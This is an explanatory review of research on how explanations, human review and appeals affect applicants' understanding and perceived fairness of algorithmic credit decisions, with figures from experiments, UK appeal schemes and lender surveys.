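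Participants got one of four explanations at random. The simplest listed six pieces of data, including some the algorithm had not used, and gave the source of each and its average for past applicants. The second showed only the factors the algorithm had used, with their importance and whether they had helped or hurt. The third added the averages and sources to this, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) gives an example of such a rule, under which the algorithm accepted an applicant with no late payments and no debt-collection accounts in the past 24 months.

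The table shows the share of correct judgements with the plain list, and how many percentage points higher or lower the other groups scored.

| | Plain list of data | Factors and importance | Combined | Combined plus exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
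| Refusal that relied too much on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored relevant factors | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Confident of being able to challenge a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

The wrong data was easy to spot because participants only had to compare two figures: the algorithm had counted a debt-collection account that did not appear in the applicant's profile. The other two errors required judgement. In one, the algorithm refused someone because of debt-collection accounts, and ignored that the applicant earned £180,000 and was using only 11% of the available credit. In the other, it ignored an income of £280,000. Only about 31% of people who saw the exact rule challenged that refusal.

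Belton and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested directly. The first is that the algorithm used only a few factors, so people who saw just those had less to look through and found the wrong entry more easily. This advantage might disappear with an algorithm that uses more data. The second is that people who can see an algorithm's logic check whether the lender followed it, and stop asking whether it makes sense.

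The results for the exact rule support the idea that people merely check whether the lender followed its logic. Adding the rule to the combined explanation reduced correct judgements from 71% to 59% for the refusal that relied too much on one factor, and from 36% to 31% for the one that ignored relevant factors. But the plain list may have had another advantage, because it put the applicant's income of £280,000 next to the average for past applicants, about £43,000, which would have made it stand out. The other explanations left income out because the algorithm hadn't used it, although participants could still find it in the applicant's profile.

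The researchers also judged whether a refusal was "wrong" using a simplified algorithm they had built from real credit files. Some lenders might sensibly refuse a high earner with recent debt-collection accounts, so participants who accepted that decision weren't necessarily careless. Still, the researchers assigned the explanations at random, so the explanations did make people more willing to accept the algorithm's decisions. The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it can't show that explaining a refusal is worse than saying nothing.

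Of the people given the plain list, 62% thought they had enough information, compared with 74% to 78% in the other groups, which included the people who judged worst. A lender that relied on satisfaction surveys would probably choose one of the explanations that made people worse at judging its decisions.

Counterfactuals, which the FCA experiment did not include, may be better for finding errors. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to act as loan officers and accept or reject eight applications, in most cases with help from an AI. They told participants that the AI was 83% accurate, but it was right on only 63% of these applications. Explanations based on the importance of factors did not clearly improve decisions. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand, but in a follow-up analysis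 those who saw them decided more accurately.

Cau and Spano conclude that counterfactuals help overall but can confuse people when the AI is already right. The usual reading of their statistical model is more encouraging, with counterfactuals more than doubling the odds of a correct decision when the AI was wrong and making almost no difference when it was right. However, they had not planned this analysis in advance, and the main comparison did not meet their strict threshold for significance. Their participants had also practised on eight other applications and learned the right answers, which a refused applicant can't do.

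Some counterfactuals can reveal discrimination even though they are useless as advice. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) gives the example of an applicant who asks what would have happened if she were male. An "even if" explanation, which states what would not have changed the decision, can also reveal discrimination. In a sample scenario from *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), a bank tells a woman that, because she is 57, it would have refused her even if she had asked for $1,397 instead of $14,318. This would save her from applying again for a smaller loan and give her grounds for a complaint about age discrimination. A lender that chooses which explanations to send has a clear reason to leave out ones like this.

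### Knowing what to change

Applicants benefit from knowing both what they have to change and by how much. *Leveraging Actionable Explanations* (2024) argues that a lender should tell people how much more income they need, as a percentage, not just that their income was too low.

Even a precise target may not be enough. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) discusses earlier research finding that a counterfactual shows people where they need to get to but not how to get there. If the applicant with 530 points owes $3,000 on cards with a total limit of $5,000, she has to repay more than $1,500 to bring her card use below 30%, and someone who has just been refused a loan may not have that much. She could ask for a higher limit instead, but if the lender counts this as a credit application, she won't gain the 10 points for making no applications.

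People also tend to read more into a counterfactual than it supports. If a lender would have approved an application with a co-applicant's income of $800, most people would assume that $1,000 would also be enough, and that the same change would work for a neighbour in a similar position. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that both assumptions can be false for a complex model. The paper proposes attaching a card to each explanation with an interpretation that is valid for the model used.

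Another solution is to give a range of values that would have led to approval, such as a monthly income between $3,400 and $4,100. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested ranges with 236 people, though they were estimating house prices with an AI's help, not trying to understand a loan decision. People who saw ranges made better estimates than people who saw no explanation. When they had all the information about a house, they were also more willing to let the AI answer for them, which was generally sensible because it made smaller errors than they did. Counterfactuals that gave a single value and lists of important factors had no significant effect on either outcome.

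The differences in accuracy between the types of explanation were not statistically significant, although Röber and colleagues describe ranges as clearly superior. No explanation made people significantly better at predicting the AI's output for a new house, either. This matters for lending because a refused applicant needs to predict how the model will assess her next application.

The clearest evidence that people misread explanations comes from a lending task. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about an AI's assessment of an application for a higher credit-card limit. One explanation was a chart showing how much each factor had raised or lowered the applicant's score. Four participants thought it also showed what would happen if a factor increased. One said that three factors had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we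 need to increase them". Applied to card use, this reasoning would lead an applicant to borrow more, which would lower her score further.

Extra explanations didn't reliably correct such mistakes. When the interviewees saw three explanations side by side, they often stuck with the one they found most intuitive and used the others to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot that answered their questions with a suitable explanation wasn't enough either, because it never told them they had misread the first explanation.

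The researchers therefore built a chatbot that first tells people what a chart can't show, then gives them an explanation that can show it. They tested it on 316 people, who saw either the chart of factors or a chart of how the score would change if only one item differed. Some test questions couldn't be answered from the chart, so the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people chose that response.

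| Help before the test | Chart of factors | Chart of one item at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Chart and a short note only | 29% | 16% |
| Chatbot that explained the chart's limits | 50% | 34% |
| Chatbot that also provided a suitable explanation | 66% | 61% |

Participants couldn't use the chatbot during the test, so they had learned something about the charts. They also did better on questions they could answer from the charts, so they hadn't just got into the habit of answering "cannot tell". But even after using the best version of the chatbot, they drew unsupported conclusions from the charts more than a third of the time. They also had to ask the chatbot at least ten questions before the test, which is more effort than some applicants will make. Xuan and colleagues did not test the chatbot with counterfactuals, although most of their interviewees misread those too.

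### Trust that the lender has not earned

An explanation can raise people's trust in a model without giving them good reason to trust it. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes an experiment with a model that predicted students' academic success using only their race and gender, even though it could have used their grades. Participants saw explanations padded with irrelevant information. Only a minority described the model as unfair or biased, and the few who reported concerns couldn't accurately say what was wrong.

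This was not a lending task, and people may look more critically at a decision about their own money. But a lender could easily pad a refusal letter in the same way, with averages, sources and a long list of factors that barely affected the decision. Even if every item were true, the applicant would be less likely to notice the one that mattered.

Well-written letters carry a similar risk. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a paper on explanations of credit risk by language models, warns that a fluent but unfounded reason can be more persuasive than the correct one. A lender can reduce this risk by checking each letter against the model's calculations. The researchers did this with the letter about the 48-month loan and found it accurate in every respect they measured. However, this check can't show whether the model was right to treat a 48-month loan as so risky. If the model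 is bad, an accurate letter may be more dangerous than a clumsy one because it gives the applicant less reason to doubt the decision.

People also confuse clarity with fairness. In a loan-approval game described in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants trusted the AI more when they could try out counterfactuals themselves, and they often treated a decision they could understand as a fair one. But a rule can be easy to understand and still be unfair, such as refusing everyone from a certain postcode.

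Understanding doesn't always increase trust. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) studied charts that explained biased models, including one that used sex to recommend loans, and found that participants who understood better trusted the models less, which is how people should react to a biased model. But participants also trusted a model more when they expected it to give them a loan, whether or not it was fair. Applicants who expect approval may therefore be the least likely to notice that a lender's algorithm is biased, and they are also unlikely to ask for an explanation.

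## What do human review, appeal and a chance to improve change?

If the applicant with 530 points believes she would have repaid the loan, she can contest the refusal and try to get it reversed. If she accepts that she was a poor risk, she can improve her finances and apply again, which researchers call recourse. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) draws this distinction and argues that computer scientists have largely neglected contesting decisions. A lender can also have a person check applications before it refuses anyone, which requires nothing from the applicant.

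People consider a lender's process clearly fairer if it allows an appeal. The evidence that human review makes it seem fairer is much weaker, even though most borrowers tell pollsters they want it. When people can apply repeatedly, whether they continue seems to depend more on their own chance of getting a loan than on how fair they think the lender is.

### One refusal, 24 versions

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) tested explanations, human review and appeals in a single experiment. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance and analysed answers from 267 people on Prolific. Each participant read about Kim, who applied to a bank online and was refused a few hours later. The researchers randomly varied four parts of the story, which gave 24 versions.

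| What varied | Versions |
|---|---|
| Explanation | None, or the weight of each factor plus three counterfactuals |
| Human review | None, or a bank employee decides if the AI has low confidence |
| Appeal | None; or Kim objects and adds information, and the same system decides again; or a human makes a new decision from the original information |
| Purpose of the loan | A home (high stakes) or a holiday (low stakes) |

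Participants rated fairness on a scale from −3 to 3. The table below gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, which is the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors.

| Factor | Rating | Effect size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Informational fairness | 0.22 | Clear increase |
| Right to appeal | Procedural fairness | 0.14 | Clear increase |
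| Human review | Procedural fairness | Below 0.01 | No effect found |

The first result is equivalent to a difference of about one standard deviation, similar to the difference Schoeffer and colleagues found between no explanation and their fullest one. The second is equivalent to a difference of roughly 0.85 standard deviations between having no appeal and having either kind of appeal.

The benefit of an appeal did not noticeably depend on whether Kim got an explanation or whether the bank used human review. The stakes also made no detectable difference to any of the three effects, although participants thought more depended on the home loan than on the holiday loan. They thought the information the bank requested was less appropriate for the holiday loan. This finding was exploratory but large (0.25), and it makes sense that people would object to a bank asking about education and dependants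 before lending money for a holiday.

Procedural fairness seemed to matter most for participants' ratings of overall fairness. Each extra point of procedural fairness was associated with a rise of 0.87 in overall fairness, compared with 0.27 for each point of informational fairness. These are only correlations, and participants annoyed by the refusal might have rated everything lower.

### How much the null result rules out

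Yurrita and colleagues chose a sample size that gave them an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, which for human review means a difference of half a standard deviation. They could easily have missed a much smaller one. With about 133 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The experiment is good evidence against a large benefit from this kind of human review, but a modest benefit or harm remains possible.

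The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were about 7.4 times as likely if human review had no effect as if it had one, which the researchers call moderate evidence for no effect. The exact figure depends on how large one expects the effect to be if there is one.

A bigger problem is that participants who read about human review couldn't tell whether anyone had looked at Kim's application. The bank employee stepped in only when the AI's confidence was low, and participants weren't told whether it was low in Kim's case. Some may reasonably have assumed that no human was involved in refusing her. However, Yurrita and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a human supervised every decision, and it found no clear effect either.

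Participants were also judging somebody else's refusal. They might have cared more about human review if the bank had refused them.

### Appeals that leave people unheard

Part of the benefit of an appeal comes from how researchers measure procedural fairness. One of the seven questions asked about correctability, which is nearly the same as asking whether an appeal exists. An appeal had a very large effect on answers to this question (0.46). It had a smaller effect on answers about whether Kim had a voice in the process (0.10), but that effect is harder to dismiss as a matter of definition.

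| | No appeal | New information, same system | Same information, human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim had a voice | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim could influence the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

All six averages are below zero. An appeal made Kim seem less powerless, but participants still didn't think she had much say. This may be because the story ended before the appeal was decided, so they never learned whether anyone had listened to her.

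The two kinds of appeal got similar ratings for procedural fairness, though participants considered the human reviewer more ethical. An earlier study led by Henrietta Lyons found that people preferred appeals that let them add new information. Yurrita and colleagues suggest the results differed because Lyons's participants compared several kinds of appeal, while theirs saw only one.

Human review of the original decision slightly lowered ratings of consistency and lack of bias. The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance and reported no clear effect on any single question, so the result is only suggestive. But it fits the argument that a loan officer's discretion can help one applicant at another's expense.

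### Three tensions in the comments

Many participants wanted more information, but some worried that people wouldn't understand it. Of the 133 who saw no explanation, 115 asked for detailed reasons. Of the 134 who saw one, 51 wanted to know more about the process or the AI, while 23 warned that more detail could make the explanation harder to follow.

They also wanted human involvement and a quick answer. Seventy-five of the 267 asked for more human involvement, including people whose version already had some, and 13 said a human should make every final decision. But 47 praised the speed of automation, partly because a quick refusal leaves Kim time to look elsewhere. A bank employee who spends 20 minutes on each application can handle only 24 in an eight-hour day, so a bank whose employees review every application has to hire many more people or make applicants wait.

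The third tension was between treating everyone the same and allowing for personal circumstances. Forty-four participants commented on the standardised process, and 39 thought it removed human bias. One wrote that it "can't be biased because it's AI", which is wrong. However, 17 participants wanted the bank to consider individual circumstances, and 47 wanted applicants to be able to discuss the decision with a person.

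Some participants suggested a compromise in which humans handle only cases near the cut-off. Kim's case looked like one of these to people who saw the explanation, because the bank would have approved a loan just 5% smaller. They might have been less keen on human involvement for an applicant far from approval.

### Applying again and again

Real applicants can stop applying, as well as answer questionnaires about fairness. Gemalmaz and Yin (2022), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Fairness Perceptions and Retention in Repeated Interactions*, built this choice into a game played by 809 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

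Each player ran an imaginary small business and was randomly assigned to a "red" or "blue" group. Players started with 600 coins, worth $1.80, and could apply to a bank's AI up to ten times. An application cost 50 coins and an approval paid 100. Only the first application was compulsory, and anyone who stopped applying left the game. After each round, players saw how often the AI had approved simulated applicants from both groups. The researchers set the approval rates as follows.

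| Version | Group | Credit score of 660 or more | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Both | 70% | 30% |
| Biased | Red | 90% | 40% |
| Biased | Blue | 50% | 20% |

With an approval chance of p, the average profit on an application is

100 × p − 50

so a player needs a 50% chance to break even. In the biased version, red players with high scores gained 40 coins per application on average, while blue players with high scores gained nothing. Players with low scores lost money on average in every version.

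On average, players did not rate the biased AI significantly less fair than the equal one, nor did they leave it sooner. But the results differed by group. Compared with players under equal treatment, blue players rated the biased AI 0.68 points lower on a scale from 6 to 30 and applied 0.69 fewer times. Both differences were statistically significant, though the first was tiny. Red players tended to rate the biased AI higher and stay longer, but neither difference was significant at the 5% level.

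High-scoring players were more critical of bias than low-scoring players. The biased AI was most popular among low scorers in the red group, whom it approved more often than the equal AI did. Gemalmaz and Yin point out that people who benefited without deserving it raised their fairness ratings the most.

A second experiment, with 636 new players, separated players' own chances of approval from their advantage over the other group. Every player was in the red group and had the same approval rates, 70% or 30% depending on their score. Only the blue group's rates varied, and were either the same as the red group's, lower (50% and 20%) or higher (90% and 40%).

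Players stayed about equally long in all three versions, which suggests that they left because of their own prospects rather than how the AI treated others. Surprisingly, they rated the AI fairest when it favoured the other group. Some explained that most people with high scores were getting loans, or that even people with low scores had a chance. They seem to have judged fairness by how readily the AI approved loans. Across both experiments combined, fairness ratings rose with the AI's overall approval rate and with any advantage for the player's own group.

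In the same combined analysis, raising a player's own chance of approval from 30% to 70% was associated with about 1.5 more applications. This is roughly to be expected in a game about coins, where the loan was a prize that players didn't have to repay. The players' colours also had no history behind them, so a real borrower who learns that a bank approves fewer people of her ethnicity may react much more strongly than a blue player.

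### When applicants can improve their score

Gemalmaz and Yin (2024), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models*, added a chance to improve. Before each application, players could pay 5 coins to try to raise their credit score by one 50-point band. In the basic version, 44% of attempts succeeded. Under the equal AI, approval rates rose by 7 percentage points per band, from 15% in the lowest to 85% in the highest. The biased AI added 10 percentage points to these rates for one group and subtracted 10 for the other.

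Moving up a band was worth an average of 7 coins per application. An attempt to improve therefore earned an average of 0.44 × 7, or about 3 coins, for each remaining application. It paid for itself if two or more remained. This was true for both groups, so the bias gave disadvantaged players no direct financial reason to try less hard.

The researchers ran the basic version with 368 people and two others with 713 people in total, in which improvement was either easier or harder for players with low scores. In a final version with 416 people, the biased AI favoured men over women and the players' groups matched their real gender. The table compares the disadvantaged group under the biased AI with players under the equal AI.

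| Version | Fairness rating (6–30) | Attempts to improve | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same difficulty for everyone | −1.41 | −0.40 | +0.08 |
| Easier for low scorers | −0.63 | −0.46 | −0.79 |
| Harder for low scorers | −2.14 | +0.24 | +0.12 |
| Women, under an AI that favoured men | −1.38 | −0.22 | +0.18 |

Only the differences in fairness ratings in the first, third and fourth rows were larger than their margins of error. Players noticed that the AI was treating their group badly, but they kept applying and trying to improve. Men didn't rate the AI that favoured them as less fair.

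Gemalmaz and Yin think that people compare their results with their own past results when improving is easy, but are more likely to compare themselves with the other group when it's hard. That would explain why the fairness rating fell most when improvement was hard for low scorers. The idea is reasonable, but the margins of error for the "easier" and "harder" versions overlap, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

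The new results also don't clearly contradict the earlier game, in which disadvantaged players applied 0.69 fewer times. The margin of error in each of the four versions includes a drop of that size, although three of the estimates are slightly above zero.

The researchers conclude that a lender shouldn't treat equal numbers of returning applicants as a sign of fairness. They also suggest that advice on how to improve could keep customers from leaving while developers fix a biased model, but stress that it can't replace the fix. The advice would certainly help the lender, but it is less clear that it would help the customers, who would keep paying to apply to a lender that was biased against them. In the game they had no other lender to try, whereas a real borrower might do better at another bank.

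### Why people still ask for a human

People may value a human mainly when they can compare the alternatives, which could explain why the preference for a human in PwC's survey did not show up in Kim's story. A survey question prompts that comparison, but each of Kim's readers saw only one version of the story.

An experiment on hiring supports this explanation. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 American job seekers pairs of AI hiring systems and asked which one in each pair they would rather be evaluated by. Job seekers were 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system if a human made the final decision, about the same increase as when the share of qualified applicants it wrongly rejected fell from 30% to 10%. The right to have a human review a rejection added 16 points, and an explanation added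 13. Job seekers may want to make an impression in a way that borrowers don't, so the exact figures may not apply to loans.

People may also want a human reviewer because they hope to persuade one. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, found that people with a stronger desire for control over their lives more strongly preferred human reviewers. They theorise that a human seems easier to influence than an algorithm. If so, someone can prefer a human reviewer without thinking that humans are fairer.

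How much a human is involved could matter too. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people see a decision maker as either human or not, and count a computer with occasional supervision as a computer. But the evidence on decisions made by humans and algorithms together is inconsistent. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a research review, describes one study in which human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem fairer, though still less fair than purely human ones.

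In a later experiment with 223 people, *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found that people rated the decision maker in a city's illegal holiday rental cases as more able and benevolent when a human was involved. People who rated the decision maker's ability and integrity higher also rated the process as fairer. But people can't switch city governments after an unfair decision, so a human safeguard may matter more there than at a bank.

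Finally, surveys rarely mention the drawbacks of human review, such as a longer wait. Lyons's earlier study found that people cared more about the type of review and how long it took than about who did it. The borrowers PwC surveyed might have answered differently if asked to choose between an automated decision today and a human one next week.

The comparison explanation has the best support. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues describe an earlier study of managers' decisions in which people preferred combining humans and algorithms in complex cases only when they saw the options side by side. Real applicants usually see one lender's process at a time, so adding a human may improve their sense of fairness less than the surveys imply.

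### A reviewer who can change the answer

Suppose the applicant with 530 points appeals on the grounds that she was in hospital when she missed her payment. One reviewer sees only her score and the cut-off of 560, and needs a manager's permission to overrule the system. With 200 cases to finish that day, he has less than two and a half minutes for hers and will almost certainly confirm the refusal. Another reviewer sees her full file and the hospital's letter, and can decide to ignore the late payment. That would raise her score to 565, enough for approval.

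Both lenders can truthfully say that a human reviews appeals. The *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists what a reviewer needs to be effective, including training, expertise, suitable intentions and a system whose decisions can be explained. The EDPS warns that adding a human alone is unlikely to prevent wrongful decisions, and that organisations shouldn't use human reviewers to avoid responsibility for their systems.

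The experiments can't show whether people would notice the difference between these two reviewers. Kim's readers learned that a human would make a completely new decision, but not how much time the human had. Wang and colleagues told job seekers only that a human review was available. The job seekers valued it about as much when the system wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants as when it wrongly rejected 10%, although an appeal that corrects errors should be worth much more when errors are common. They may have seen an appeal as a matter of respect. Whatever the reason, borrowers might think almost as well of a lender that offers a useless appeal as of one that offers a good one, at least until they use it.

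Even a good reviewer usually deals with one case at a time. If a lender adds points for an eastern postcode, an applicant from the west may win her appeal while the rule continues to count against her neighbours. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju, 2023) proposes that developers record their reasons for the choices behind a system, such as which data it uses, and explain them to the people affected so that they can challenge those choices. The paper does not test the idea, and few people who need a loan soon will have time to dispute how a system was built.

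### How often appeals succeed

Some of the best-documented appeals come from British business lending. In April 2011 the main banks began letting firms with a turnover of up to £25 million appeal against refusals, and an independent reviewer, Russel Griggs, oversaw the process.

| Period | Appeals | Share successful |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 2,177 | 39.5% |
| Year covered by the third annual report | 3,518 | About a third |
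| First nine months of 2014 | 2,810 | 20.8% |

The figures come from Image Reports' *Appeal bank borrowing rejections urges FPB* and City AM's *Small firms win appeals* and *Banks treat small firms better as fewer loan rejections overturned*. Griggs thought the success rate fell because banks were making better initial decisions. But more firms had also heard of the scheme, and some of the new appellants may have had weaker cases. About 860 appeals succeeded in the first year and about 580 in the nine months of 2014, or nearly 780 at an annual rate, so the number of successes fell much less than the percentage did.

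Ireland's Credit Review Office, which can review refusals of business loans up to €3 million, had a success rate of 56%, according to TheJournal.ie's *Been knocked back for a business loan?* (2014).

Firms with a good case are presumably more likely to appeal, and many never learned that they could, so the 40% and 56% rates don't show how often banks were wrong across all the firms they refused. The Law Society of Scotland's *Loosening the purse strings* reports that both the government and Griggs thought too few businesses knew about the British scheme. After about 8,000 appeals, the scheme had released an extra £40 million, or roughly £12,500 per successful appeal.

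The figures are also more than ten years old and don't separate automated refusals from human ones, though TaxAssist's *Banks judging SMEs "harshly" during lending appeals* reports that banks sometimes based refusals on the owners' personal credit scores. But a business owner can bring accounts, orders and a plan to an appeal, while someone refused a credit card has much less to add unless her file contains a mistake, so her chances could be quite different.

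British banks still offer business appeals, and their procedures go further than either kind of appeal in Kim's story, which gave her a new reviewer or a chance to add information, but not both. Ulster Bank's *How to appeal a business lending decision* gives firms 30 days to ask for a reassessment by a team that took no part in the original decision. Royal Bank of Scotland's *How to appeal a business lending decision* describes a similar process, in which the team also examines how the bank reached its decision and may ask for more information. Lloyds Bank's *Lending appeals* invites firms to appeal if they think the bank has overlooked some of their circumstances. Combining a new reviewer with a chance to add information might have made people feel that Kim had more of a voice.

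A high success rate for appeals can mean that reviewers are catching mistakes, or that the bank gives in to anyone who complains. To show which is happening, a bank would have to publish the repayment rates for loans granted on appeal and for its ordinary loans.

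## What do lenders expect of a credit algorithm?

Lenders have to consider how a credit algorithm performs across thousands of loans. They want it to rank applicants accurately by risk, make money, answer quickly and treat identical applications identically. They also need reasons for its decisions that will satisfy a regulator, and evidence that the results are fair.

These aims can conflict, and a lender's own staff disagree about which matter most. Most bankers in one recent survey would accept a model nobody can explain if it performed better. Field studies suggest that loan officers improve on an algorithm when they have information about the borrower that the algorithm lacks, and otherwise add little or do harm. Lenders may be able to narrow the gaps between groups without losing much accuracy, but the figures in the most detailed recent study of this are unreliable.

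### Managers, model builders and loan officers

Managers answer for profit, so even small differences in accuracy matter to them. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans on the terms used in the opening section, earning $800 on each repaid loan and losing $6,000 on each default. If 5% of the borrowers default, the profit is

950 × 800 − 50 × 6,000 = $460,000

A model that cuts defaults to 4.5% adds $34,000, or about 7%. But if it needs documents that take three days to check, and 100 of the 1,000 borrowers go elsewhere in the meantime, the lender is worse off than before.

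ProgramBusiness' *Experian Study Highlights Growing Role of AI in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes a survey of 200 decision makers at financial institutions, who expected AI to bring greater efficiency, more accurate credit decisions and better control of risk. Experian, a credit bureau that sells AI tools to lenders, commissioned the survey, so it had a reason to emphasise these benefits.

Data scientists and loan officers tend to look at different things when judging fairness. *Towards Responsible AI* (Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues, 2022) describes separate online workshops with six data scientists and six loan officers from an Italian bank. Both groups examined 1,000 real, anonymised loan applications and discussed how they would check whether the decisions were fair.

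The data scientists mostly compared groups, and wanted several statistical measures to choose from. They were wary of comparing individuals, and one asked, "How do we assess that two people are similar?" They also wanted people to check a model before the bank adopted it, after which the model could presumably make most of the lending decisions.

The loan officers knew that young people, foreigners and people without a credit history often did badly, but they spent more time on individual cases, and especially on whether the applicant could afford the loan. One asked why someone who could afford the repayments should get a different answer for a car than for healthcare. The officers saw the model as support for their own judgement. One who had spent two years in a small-town branch said staff could add "soft information", things they learn from dealing with a customer that don't appear in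 the file.

The officers didn't always agree. One pointed out that the bank refused foreign applicants about 10% more often, while another thought a gap between Italian and foreign applicants was normal because Italians usually earn more. In effect, they disagreed about whether to compare all applicants or only those with similar incomes.

Six loan officers and six data scientists at one bank can't represent the whole industry. Four of the data scientists worked closely on AI fairness, so they may have cared about it more than most model builders. Nakao and colleagues found the two groups' needs surprisingly similar overall. Still, a bank could satisfy its data scientists with good group statistics while its loan officers continued to see individual refusals they thought were wrong.

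### What lenders say in surveys

The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI use in financial firms, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms surveyed used AI. Of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions, 80% had deployed AI agents, which are programs that can carry out a series of steps by themselves, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents for sensitive tasks such as approving customer outcomes, or planned to within a year.

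The survey suggests that firms are cautious about giving the newest systems open-ended power over customers. It doesn't show that British lenders rarely automate loan decisions, since it also covered insurers and investment firms, and a lender can use a scorecard with a cut-off, which isn't an AI agent, to refuse an applicant without anyone looking at the file.

The previous survey, the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), gives more detail about what firms check. It covered 118 firms and all their uses of AI, not just lending.

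| What firms reported in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|
| Monitor accuracy or similar measures | 88% |
| Use some method to explain the AI's results | 81% |
| Monitor operational efficiency | 74% |
| Monitor robustness and stability | 72% |
| Have AI-specific practices for data ethics, bias and fairness | 34% |
| Rely on general practices for data ethics, bias and fairness | 40% |
| Only partly understand the AI they use | 46% |

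A firm can have a practice on bias without ever comparing approval rates, so having one doesn't show much. The last figure is more worrying for borrowers, because a lender that doesn't understand its model will struggle to explain a refusal or correct a mistake. Firms attributed their partial understanding largely to models they had bought from other companies, and dependence on outside suppliers has probably grown since. According to DIGIT, outside suppliers provided 39% of firms' AI systems in 2026, up from 33% in 2024, and 53% of the systems that firms considered most important.

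In Gibson (2026), *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI*, 63% of 300 banking leaders from 31 countries said they would use a "black-box" model, whose workings nobody can see, if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable one. Liquidity concerns a bank's own supply of cash, so some respondents may have been thinking of uses other than loan refusals.

EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) adds that 10% of the same bankers said AI already made autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale in their banks, and 76% expected it to within five years. As reasons for limiting such decisions, 79% cited distrust of the data and 77% cited regulation or compliance. SAS and Microsoft, which sponsored the survey, sell software to banks and benefit from a finding that banks are rushing into AI without enough controls.

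### Testing the model

Before a lender relies on a model, someone other than the builder normally validates it by testing it on applications the builder didn't use. The validator has to check ranking and calibration separately. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 approved borrowers a 5% chance of default, and 80 of them default instead of the expected 50. The model may have ranked all the applicants correctly by risk, but its probabilities were too low, and the lender makes $256,000 instead of $460,000.

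Testing has to continue after launch, because a model built when jobs were plentiful may underestimate defaults in a recession. Modellers call this kind of change "drift". Only 19% of the bankers in the sponsored survey said their bank monitored drift in real time, but this is less of a concern in lending, where missed payments take months to appear. DIGIT's figures for Britain are better evidence of a problem. Of the firms that answered the detailed questions, 94% had firm-wide AI policies or principles, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews.

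*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) proposes handling fairness like other risks. The model's developers would measure the gaps between groups, independent validators would test them as rigorously as they test accuracy, and internal auditors would check that both had done their jobs. This would suit managers who want fairness they can document. But a lender focused on passing the test might simply refuse more people from the better-off group.

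### When a person overrules the algorithm

Even a well-tested model lacks some information, so many lenders let staff override it by approving someone below the cut-off or refusing someone above it. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested whether this discretion helps in an experiment with 428 lenders and nearly 500,000 borrowers, though the lenders were firms offering trade credit, which lets business customers pay for goods later.

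The lenders all used a scoring company's model, which estimated whether each customer would pay late and recommended a credit limit. Half of the lenders, chosen at random, also had a slider for changing the recommendation. A flour mill that knew a bakery had just won a supermarket contract, for example, could raise the bakery's limit from $50,000 to $60,000. The gap between actual lending and the model's recommendations grew by 18% more among lenders with the slider. These lenders moved credit from some customers to others without lending more overall.

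On average, the customers of lenders with the slider then paid more promptly and had better credit scores. But the improvement came entirely from private firms with neither public accounts nor a social-media presence, so the model had little information about them. Discretion made no detectable difference for other private firms or for public companies.

Where lenders were competing for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but also gained larger sales orders. This wasn't necessarily a mistake, because a supplier earns money from selling goods as well as from being paid on time, and the model predicted only late payment. A consumer lender doesn't sell goods, so this result may not apply to personal loans. The experiment was also short, and Costello sits on the scoring company's advisory board.

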